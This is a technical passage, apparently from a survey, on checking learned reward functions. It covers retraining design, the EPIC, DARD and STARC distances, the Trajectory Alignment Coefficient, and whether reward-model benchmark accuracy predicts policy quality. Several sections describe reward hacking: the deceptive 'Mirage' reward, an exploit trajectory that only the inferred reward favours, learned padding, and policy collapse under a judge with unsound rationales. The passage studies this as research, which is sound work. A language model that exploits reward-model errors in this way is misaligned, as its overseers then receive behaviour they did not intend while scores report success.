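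Training five relearners for each of ten reward fits, in both the original environment and one altered version, takes 100 million steps at a million steps per run. Testing ten reward checkpoints (snapshots from different stages of fitting) per fit, instead of only the finished reward, raises the total to a billion steps, because each snapshot needs its own relearners. Checkpoints of a relearner take much less compute, since they come from an existing run and the experimenter only has to score them. The policies trained on $R$ add five runs per environment, because all the reward fits can share them.

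Gleave and colleagues compared the time needed with and without retraining in PointMass, a small task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. They made 25 comparisons among five rewards. They estimate that training the policies with three seeds takes 14,745 seconds, or about four hours. A quick estimate of EPIC, a distance between rewards that needs no policy training, took 17 seconds.

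The reported time and step count for policy training don't match. One run of a million steps took 983 seconds, so the reported 14,745 seconds is exactly 15 runs, three for each of the five rewards. But the reported 75 million steps would be 75 runs, three for each of the 25 comparisons, and would have taken about 20 hours. Fifteen runs are enough, because the experimenter can score a policy trained on one reward under all five. The step count should therefore be 15 million.

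The quick estimate is almost 900 times faster than training but rough. Its 95% confidence intervals were up to 0.023 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, narrow enough to tell 0.05 from 0.5 but not from 0.06. The full version's intervals were no wider than 0.006, but it took 6,738 seconds, nearly half as long as training the policies. It still needed only 65,536 environment steps, so it saves far more when steps are slow or costly to collect.

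On real equipment, the steps may be dangerous as well as expensive. Wulfe and colleagues point out that testing experimental policies is often unacceptable in autonomous driving or healthcare. Off-policy evaluation can remove the danger by estimating a new policy's return from recorded data, but it still requires training the policy.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an experimenter fits $m$ rewards with the same method and trains $k$ relearners on each. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation in quality between reward fits, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation in true return between relearners trained on the same reward. The average true return over all $mk$ runs then has variance

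$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{mk}$$

More relearners per fit reduce only the second term. With $\sigma_r = 10$, $\sigma_s = 20$ and 50 runs in total, the choice of $m$ matters a lot:

| Fits × relearners per fit | Variance from fits | Variance from relearners | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 100 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 × 10 | 20 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 50 × 1 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

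McKinney and colleagues used the 10 × 5 design in HalfCheetah. The 50 runs in this design aren't independent, because five relearners share each reward. In this example, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 3.2 instead of 4.2.

The 50 × 1 design is the most precise, but it can't show whether a low score came from a bad reward or an unlucky relearner. It also requires 50 reward fits, each of which may need new feedback. If one fit costs as much as $c$ relearner runs, the most precise design for a fixed budget has

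$$k = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{c}$$

relearners per fit. That comes to two here if a fit costs the same as a relearner, and four if it costs four times as much. With equal costs, 20 fits with two relearners each cost the same as the 10 × 5 design and lower the standard error from 4.2 to 3.9.

All this assumes the aim is to judge a learning method. Someone who wants to know whether one particular reward is usable has no reason to fit others, and can use the whole budget to train relearners on that reward. Sixteen relearners would give a standard error of 5.

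Comparing two methods takes more runs than many experimenters can do. With the same standard deviations, detecting a true difference of 10 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level requires 79 fits per method, with one relearner each. Occasional failures are also easy to miss. If one relearner in ten fails on a certain reward, there is a 59% chance that five relearners will show no failures, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 29 relearners.

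*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) shows how large seed noise can be. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues trained policies in Reacher, where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. One of their rewards was the true reward with added shaping, and another was the same except that it returned random noise for physically impossible transitions. A policy never encounters such transitions in training, so the two rewards should have produced the same results. The average true returns over five runs were 78.4 and 83.4, with standard errors of 3.2 and 0.7. An experimenter who didn't know how the rewards were made might have concluded that the second was better.

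Scores varied even more between runs when the reward was learned from comparisons. Policies trained on it averaged 32.8 over five runs with a standard error of 5.0, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 between runs, compared with 2.5 for policies trained on the true reward. Each run used a newly fitted reward, so the figures don't show how much of the variation came from fitting the reward and how much from training the policy.

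### Ways to reduce the cost

Running relearners in parallel saves time but not computation. On 15 machines, the PointMass comparison would take 16 minutes instead of four hours. Gleave and colleagues also used eight parallel copies of the environment in each run. Graphics processors gave them no benefit, because the observations were so small that moving data to and from the processor took more time than the processor saved.

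Shaping can shorten each run, but the search for good shaping in EvIL, described earlier, used 19,200 training runs. That search makes sense only for someone who will train many policies on the same reward.

Screening rewards with short training runs avoids full runs on those that obviously don't work. An experimenter with 50 rewards could train one policy on each for 100,000 steps, then train five policies for a million steps on each of the best ten. This takes 55 million steps, compared with 250 million for five full runs on all 50. But short runs favour rewards that are easy to learn from, and they miss errors that appear only after long training. The ten selected rewards are also better than a typical reward from the same method, so an evaluation of the method has to count the rejected rewards as failures.

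A distance between rewards can help an experimenter choose which ones to retrain on. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues trained policies on reward checkpoints from throughout fitting and found that the policies' regret closely followed each checkpoint's distance from the true reward. After checking this relationship on a few checkpoints, an experimenter could have computed only the distance for the rest.

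### How EPIC compares two rewards

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) calculates the distance between two rewards in three steps. It is designed to give a distance of zero when the rewards are equivalent, meaning they differ only by scaling and potential shaping.

1. Remove the shaping. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

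where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are random states drawn independently of each other.

2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over the coverage distribution, the set of transitions chosen for the comparison.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

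The first step works because raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers the reward for every transition out of $s$ by 1, which lowers the average of those rewards by 1 too. Subtracting the average therefore cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels changes in the potential of the next state in the same way.

For example, an agent can stay in its room or move between rooms X and Y, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The true reward is 1 for moving from X to Y. The shaped version uses a potential of 0 in X and −1 in Y.

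| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| X to Y | 1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Y to X | 0 | 1 | 0.225 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 0.1 | −0.225 |

Without step 1, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.28 and look opposed, although they rank all policies identically. Converting the shaped reward for moving from X to Y requires the average reward for leaving each room, with the next room chosen at random. The averages are 0.05 for X, 0.55 for Y and 0.3 overall, so the converted reward is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.55 - 0.05 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.275$. The true reward converts to the same number, and the two converted rewards also match for the other three transitions, so the EPIC distance is 0.

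A simpler measure, which Gleave and colleagues call episode return correlation, skips the first step and correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. Shaping cancels out of these totals if all episodes share the same starting state and the same final state. In PointMass, where starting states are random, this measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

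Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If $\hat{\pi}$ is an optimal policy for $\hat{R}$, then in a finite environment

$$\text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \hat{R})$$

Here $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward, and $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that optimal policies for $R$ or $\hat{R}$ make. $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability that such a policy makes a given transition is at most $K$ times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

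In the earlier button example, the optimal policy for $\hat{R}$ pressed the button at every step, but button presses made up only 0.1% of the data, so $K$ is at least 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lVert R \rVert_2 = 0.5$, the bound is 80,000 times the distance. Regret can't exceed 10 in that environment, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.000125. Even with $K = 10$, the distance would have to be below 0.0125, which is less than half the smallest distance Gleave and colleagues measured for any learned reward in PointMaze.

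The bound is therefore more useful as a theoretical guarantee than for calculating likely losses. It shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments with different dynamics, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there. To find $K$, however, an experimenter would need to know the optimal policy for $\hat{R}$, and the reason for using EPIC was to avoid searching for that policy. With a uniform coverage distribution over all conceivable transitions, $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 324 for nine states and four actions. Leaving out transitions that can't happen gives a smaller $K$.

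A large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large regret. In the environment mentioned earlier, which moves the agent to a random state, regret is zero for any two rewards that depend only on the state, however different they are. So no distance computed without knowledge of the environment can put a lower bound on regret.

### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the inferred reward on transitions that can't happen. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A neural network hasn't been trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. These values enter the averages and can distort the distance even if the inferred reward is accurate on every possible transition.

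Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the three steps but draws the random next states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ one that can follow $s'$. The last term still pairs two states that may not follow each other, but they are usually close together. Shaping cancels as before.

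The difference matters for learned rewards. In Reacher, with transitions from random actions, the results were as follows:

| Reward | EPIC distance from $R$ | DARD distance from $R$ | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped $R$, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned by regression on shaped $R$ | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

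Policies trained on $R$ itself scored 82.4. EPIC puts the reward learned from comparisons closer to $R$ than the one learned by regression, although policies trained on the comparison-based reward did far worse. DARD ranks the three rewards correctly. To confirm the cause of EPIC's error, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on the kind of impossible transitions EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was only 0.027, so EPIC works much better when the learned reward was trained on those transitions.

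A DARD distance is hard to interpret on its own. In a second environment, where an agent avoids bouncing balls on its way to a goal, the reward learned from comparisons had a DARD distance of 0.110, larger than in Reacher. Yet policies trained on it scored 10.8, better than the 9.6 scored by policies trained on $R$. Because the same distance can accompany success in one environment and failure in another, an experimenter can use DARD to compare rewards within an environment but can't set one passing threshold for all environments.

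DARD also needs a model of the environment, and it assumes that the environment will be much the same when someone uses the reward. Using learned models, Wulfe and colleagues mostly got distances close to those from accurate simulators. They warn against using DARD where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot takes tiny steps and the reward is its distance to the goal, because the conversion subtracts most of what the transitions have in common and leaves mainly noise.

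### STARC: bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) found that DARD can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions. In its example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are both 0 on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. The two rewards therefore have the same effect on any agent, but the DARD distance between them is greater than zero.

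Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances. Each one converts both rewards to a standard form, divides each result by its size, and measures how far apart they are. The standard form removes shaping, and also differences in how a reward is split among an action's possible outcomes when the expected reward is the same. If pressing a button leads to a win half the time, a reward of 2 for winning and 0 for losing has the same effect as a reward of 1 for pressing the button. EPIC and DARD would treat these rewards as different because they compare values for each outcome separately.

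One way to get the standard form is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\big] - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the fixed policy's expected return from state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The result measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy all along. An experimenter can estimate $V$ by ordinary means in any environment suitable for reinforcement learning. The fixed policy never changes, so there is no need to search for a good one.

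For a given environment, Skalse and colleagues prove bounds on the true return that can be lost by switching from one policy to another that scores higher under $\hat{R}$. The largest such loss, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst possible true returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance and at least a smaller constant times it. The distance is therefore zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. STARC distances grow with the angle between the two rewards after removing the directions that don't affect policies, so the geometry is the same as in Karwowski and colleagues' account of overoptimisation.

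The lower bound is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' argument about environments that move the agent at random, because STARC takes the environment into account. In those environments, the standard form of any reward that depends only on states is zero, so the STARC distance between any two such rewards is also zero.

A relearner can also succeed when the distance is large, because the lower bound concerns the most damaging preference, which may be between two policies that no optimiser would choose. In the earlier example, the true ranking was A, B, C and the inferred ranking was A, C, B, so regret was zero as long as A was available. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the inferred rewards are 2, 0 and 1, the STARC distance is still half its maximum because B and C are in the wrong order.

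Skalse and colleagues also object to EPIC's regret bound because it depends on the size of $R$. A reward can have large values that barely affect which policy is best, for example because of heavy shaping. The bound then allows regret as large as the whole range of achievable returns, even when the EPIC distance is small. Skalse and colleagues instead measure regret relative to that range, and show that EPIC does not bound this relative regret.

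The STARC paper tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Changing how STARC measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of these settings lowered EPIC's to 0.052. The rewards were random rather than learned from data, and the policies were exactly optimal. The results are therefore better evidence about the mathematics than about how well STARC predicts the true return of a policy trained on a learned reward.

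In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated from samples, which can be noisy. In Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the actual distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, with 1.26 for a reward that included a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

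### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare rewards on single transitions. A different measure compares how two rewards rank whole trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the experimenter ranks the same pairs by their return under the reward being tested, and the coefficient is

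$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. With 7 agreements, 1 disagreement and 2 pairs tied only under the reward, it is $6/\sqrt{10 \times 8} = 0.67$. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula. Shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

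A person can also rank gambles between trajectories, which may expose errors that single trajectories don't. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a self-driving car a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A person would rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. But a car that completes its trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks this gamble above staying parked. Someone who would rather leave the car parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs these four options form, which lowers the coefficient to 0.67.

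Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between rewards for a small simulated task. Their success rate at choosing rewards that trained good policies rose by 41% when they could see the coefficient. The study was small, but it is direct evidence that the coefficient can help predict the result of retraining.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses this coefficient to evaluate a method that learns rewards from comparisons of imagined trajectories. The tests use the pandemic, diabetes and traffic simulations, where training even one policy takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is intractable. Instead of retraining, the paper therefore compares how the inferred and true rewards rank 500 real trajectories. In one of the diabetes tests, the method reached a coefficient of 0.85, while a reward that a language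 model wrote directly from the same task description reached 0.27.

The paper argues that the coefficient has an advantage over retraining because it checks how a reward ranks all the trajectories, not just the behaviour it ranks highest. But a policy trained on the reward will learn the highest-ranked behaviour. Suppose one of the 500 trajectories shows a harmful exploit that is the worst under $R$ but the best under $\hat{R}$, and the two rewards rank the other trajectories identically. The rankings differ only on the 499 of 124,750 pairs that include the exploit, so the coefficient is still 0.992, although an optimiser would choose the exploit.

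Often the exploit won't be among the trajectories. The 500 trajectories came from checkpoints of a policy trained on the true reward, and that training did not push the policy towards behaviour that only the inferred reward favours. The paper says that it focuses on aligned rewards rather than on rewards that can train policies, so a high coefficient there shouldn't count as passing a retraining test.

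### A reward designed to fool the measures

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to test EPIC on such errors. In PointMaze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. They measured Mirage's EPIC distance from $R$ using transitions from random actions, an expert, and a mixture that switched randomly between the two.

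| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state-and-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances computed with any of the three kinds of data are a good guide to the retraining results, since relearners did well on the first two rewards and badly on the AIRL rewards. But with random or expert data, Mirage has a smaller distance than all four, even though policies trained on it had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

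The expert goes straight to the goal without coming near the mirage, so the error doesn't appear in its data. The estimated distance was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself. Random actions rarely reach the mirage, but often enough to make the estimate unstable. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards stayed within 1% of their averages. An unusually wide interval can therefore be a sign that a few rare transitions have a large effect on the estimate.

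The mixture works because the expert's moves take the agent round the wall and the random moves then take it away from the usual route. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions for this reason. They knew where the error was, but in a large environment, a mixture of random and expert behaviour may still miss the states that a faulty reward favours. The natural remedy would be to add transitions from a policy trained on $\hat{R}$, but that requires training a policy, which EPIC was supposed to avoid.

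Very poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random agent to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance for the regression reward rose to 0.705, close to the 0.713 for the failed state-only AIRL reward. Within the square, the true reward varies so little that small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation.

### Comparing rewards when the true reward is unknown

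EPIC, DARD and STARC need the value of $R$ on thousands of individual transitions, so they suit benchmarks but not tasks whose true reward nobody can write down. Retraining can still be used for such a task, because people can watch the new policy and judge whether it does what they want. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can also be used without $R$, since a person's rankings can take its place, but each comparison then takes human time and may contain mistakes.

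If $R$ exists but takes a lot of resources to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest evaluating it on a limited number of transitions, fitting a substitute reward to the results, and comparing learned rewards with the substitute. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.02 of $R$ and a learned reward is within 0.05 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.07 of $R$. The experimenter has to establish the 0.02 bound with data that cover the relevant transitions, or the substitute may hide an error like Mirage's.

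An experimenter without access to $R$ can still measure the distances between several learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar rewards from different methods or datasets is more likely to be correct, because the rewards were learned independently. This argument is weaker if the rewards share annotators, data or a starting model. The distances between them may then be small because they have the same errors, even if all of them would train a policy to do the wrong thing.

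## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the language model that results

Language-model developers rarely have the values of $R$ needed to compute EPIC and similar distances, and training a language model on every candidate reward model is expensive. They usually rely on a benchmark instead. Each benchmark item is a prompt with two fixed answers and a label marking the better one. A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it scores the marked answer higher. The benchmark can replace retraining only if reward models with higher accuracy also produce better language models.

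*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for counselling dialogue built from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy. Each pair contains the counsellor's reply from the case, labelled as better, and a reply written by a language model instructed to include a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client. Three practitioners checked 200 pairs and agreed with the labels 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

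### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy does not measure the size of a reward model's mistakes. Suppose padding an answer with filler always makes it worse, and a reward model scores the padded version 0.1 lower on 90% of prompts but 2 points higher on the other 10%. Its accuracy on such pairs is 90%. But a policy that pads every answer raises its average score from the reward model by $0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.11$ per prompt, so training encourages padding.

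A benchmark also can't include answers that the policy only starts to write during training. The faulty replies in PRMB contain faults that Zhou and colleagues thought to ask for, and an optimised policy may learn to write replies with other faults that the reward model overrates.

Finally, accuracy doesn't show how much the scores vary across the policy's own answers, which affects how fast the policy learns. In this invented example, a policy has three possible answers to a prompt:

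| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score from model P | Score from model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Reward model P ranks all three pairs correctly. Q ranks B above C, so its accuracy is only 67%. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each step changes an answer's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) in proportion to

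$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat{R}(y) - \text{average score under } \pi\big]$$

Under P, the two common answers have nearly the same score and C almost never appears, so the policy hardly changes. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it gives answer B 51% of the time, and its true return has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. After the same training under Q, the policy gives B 94% of the time and its true return is 0.47. With enough training, P would produce the higher true return, because it eventually leads the policy to C.

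Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one if its scores vary too little across the policy's outputs. This variation depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. Many training algorithms divide the scores by their standard deviation, which weakens the effect.

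Best-of-n avoids some of these problems because it uses only the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so the size of the differences and the spread of the scores don't matter. This gives some reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-n results better than training results. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Align* that Malik and colleagues found this pattern with *RewardBench 2* (2025). Its scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but often failed to predict how well a policy trained with reinforcement learning performed.

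*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Frick and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to predict that quality, and checked it by training language models with DPO and having users of a public platform vote on the results. Lai and colleagues object that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so this check doesn't cover training in which the policy keeps writing new ones.

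### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues study *generative* reward models, which write a rationale before naming the better of two answers. They compared two of these judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound rationale, Qwen3-14B | Unsound rationale, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
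| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train a policy with 8 billion parameters, with identical settings and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy received a reward of 1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the reference also received −1. The reward rose steadily under both judges. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

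The last two columns of the table suggest why. They give the share of correct choices that the judge justified with the wrong reason. In one example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is clinical. A judge that picks the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points gets the pair right, but a policy trained on that judge may learn to write bullet points.

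To find correct choices made for the wrong reason, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each pair and check whether the judge had given the same decisive reason. Their fidelity score counts only choices that are correct for the right reason. On HelpSteer3, the score is $0.741 \times (1 - 0.400) = 44.5\%$ for Qwen3-14B and $0.747 \times (1 - 0.590) = 30.6\%$ for RRM-32B. A judge's written rationale may not describe what determined its choice, so the score is indirect evidence about what the judge rewards.

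Across all the judges that they used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the policies' average test score, and fidelity had a correlation of 0.947. Lai and colleagues don't give the number of judges, but seven reproduce the published correlations if the policy trained on RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. The other six are two Qwen3 models and four judges trained from them. Leaving out RRM-32B changes the comparison considerably:

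| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A single judge accounts for most of accuracy's apparent failure as a predictor. That judge still matters, because a developer who picked the more accurate of the two judges on HelpSteer3 would have picked the one that ruined the policy. But the experiment is much better evidence that a bad judge can go undetected when judges are compared by accuracy than that accuracy is generally a poor predictor.

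The remaining judges are also closely related, and Lai and colleagues trained two of them specifically to give sound rationales. Within this group, a judge with higher fidelity doesn't always produce a better policy. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose the correct answer lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but raised the resulting policy's average score from 59.1 to 59.4.

### What so few reward models can show

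In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) test whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Each test item pairs two answers of good general quality, only one of which meets the user's stated needs. To check the benchmark, they ranked six reward models by their accuracy on it, and again by the results of best-of-16 and PPO with a half-billion-parameter policy. A larger language model scored the policy's answers against each user's needs.

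The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

The ranks don't support so strong a conclusion:

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by best-of-16 | Rank by PPO |
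|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark ranks the best reward model first, but the model it ranks last produced the second-best results with both methods. With six reward models, a random ranking would match or exceed the PPO correlation of 0.37 about one time in four, and a correlation would have to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. The PPO correlation is also fragile, as it would fall to 0.26 if Skywork-1B and Skywork-3B, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points, swapped places.

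Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but the sample still contains only six reward models.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, provide another small comparison, though they don't calculate a correlation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by DPO on preferences from each of several reward models, and measured its win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Five of the reward models also appear in their benchmark results, assuming the same names refer to the same versions. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench and RubricRM 82.7%, but the policy trained with ArmoRM averaged 42.2 and the one trained with RubricRM averaged 47.1. RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a reward model, ranked RubricRM above ArmoRM,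 in line with the policies' win rates.

The table puts approximate 95% intervals on the correlations with accuracy. The figures for Chen and colleagues are calculated from their published scores.

| Experiment | Reward models | Optimiser | Benchmark | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
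| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Personalized RewardBench | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | DPO | RewardBench | −0.30 | −0.93 to 0.79 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | DPO | RM-Bench | 0.63 | −0.57 to 0.97 |

Every interval includes both a strong positive correlation and a negative one. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats related reward models as independent. An experimenter would need about 47 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and 14 to detect one of 0.7. Small experiments can still produce clear counterexamples, such as RRM-32B and InternLM2-1.8B, which are more useful evidence than the correlations.

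### A controlled run of 100 steps

A developer can compare a few specific reward models without a correlation by training one policy on each and keeping everything else the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnGRICH* with four generative reward models they had trained from the same 12-billion-parameter model by different methods. Their own method, EnGRICH, uses human critiques to teach the reward model which points its rationale should cover.

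Each policy started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained for 100 steps on prompts from HelpSteer3 with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Li and colleagues then tested the policies on three benchmarks that were not used in the training reward. IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer follows explicit instructions, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use language models to judge the answers.

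| Training method of the reward model | Its average accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Correct choices only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The reward model with the highest accuracy produced the best policy on all three tests. Across the four reward models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with the average test score. A single reward model makes accuracy look like an excellent predictor here, the opposite of what happened with RRM-32B. The other three have almost the same accuracy and produced almost the same results, so they add little evidence either way.

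Some of the differences are small. The IFEval scores of the starting policy and the EnGRICH policy correspond to 459 and 471 correct answers out of 541, and the standard error of each score is about 1.5 percentage points. Repeating the whole run with new random seeds would show whether the gain of 12 answers is more than luck.

It is also doubtful that 100 steps is enough to expose exploitation. In Yang and colleagues' checklist experiment, the decline on medical questions began only around step 240. If distance from the starting policy grows in proportion to the number of steps, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that a run that peaks at step 240 has reached 78% of its best gain by step 100. Its true score is still rising then, so nothing would look wrong. Steps aren't fully comparable across experiments, since batch sizes and learning rates differ, but a policy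 that is still improving at step 100 could easily be worse at step 500.

Three of the four policies got slightly worse at following checkable instructions, as measured by IFEval, while their scores from the Arena-Hard judge rose by 3.6 to 4.5 points. The IFEval losses may be an early sign of trouble, but they are only four to seven answers per policy, well within the noise. A longer run could show whether they grow.

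The choice of prompts makes the test easier too. The reward models were trained on HelpSteer3 data, so Li and colleagues tested them on the kind of prompt their training had best prepared them for. A stricter test would use prompts from other sources, score checkpoints well beyond step 100, and repeat each run.

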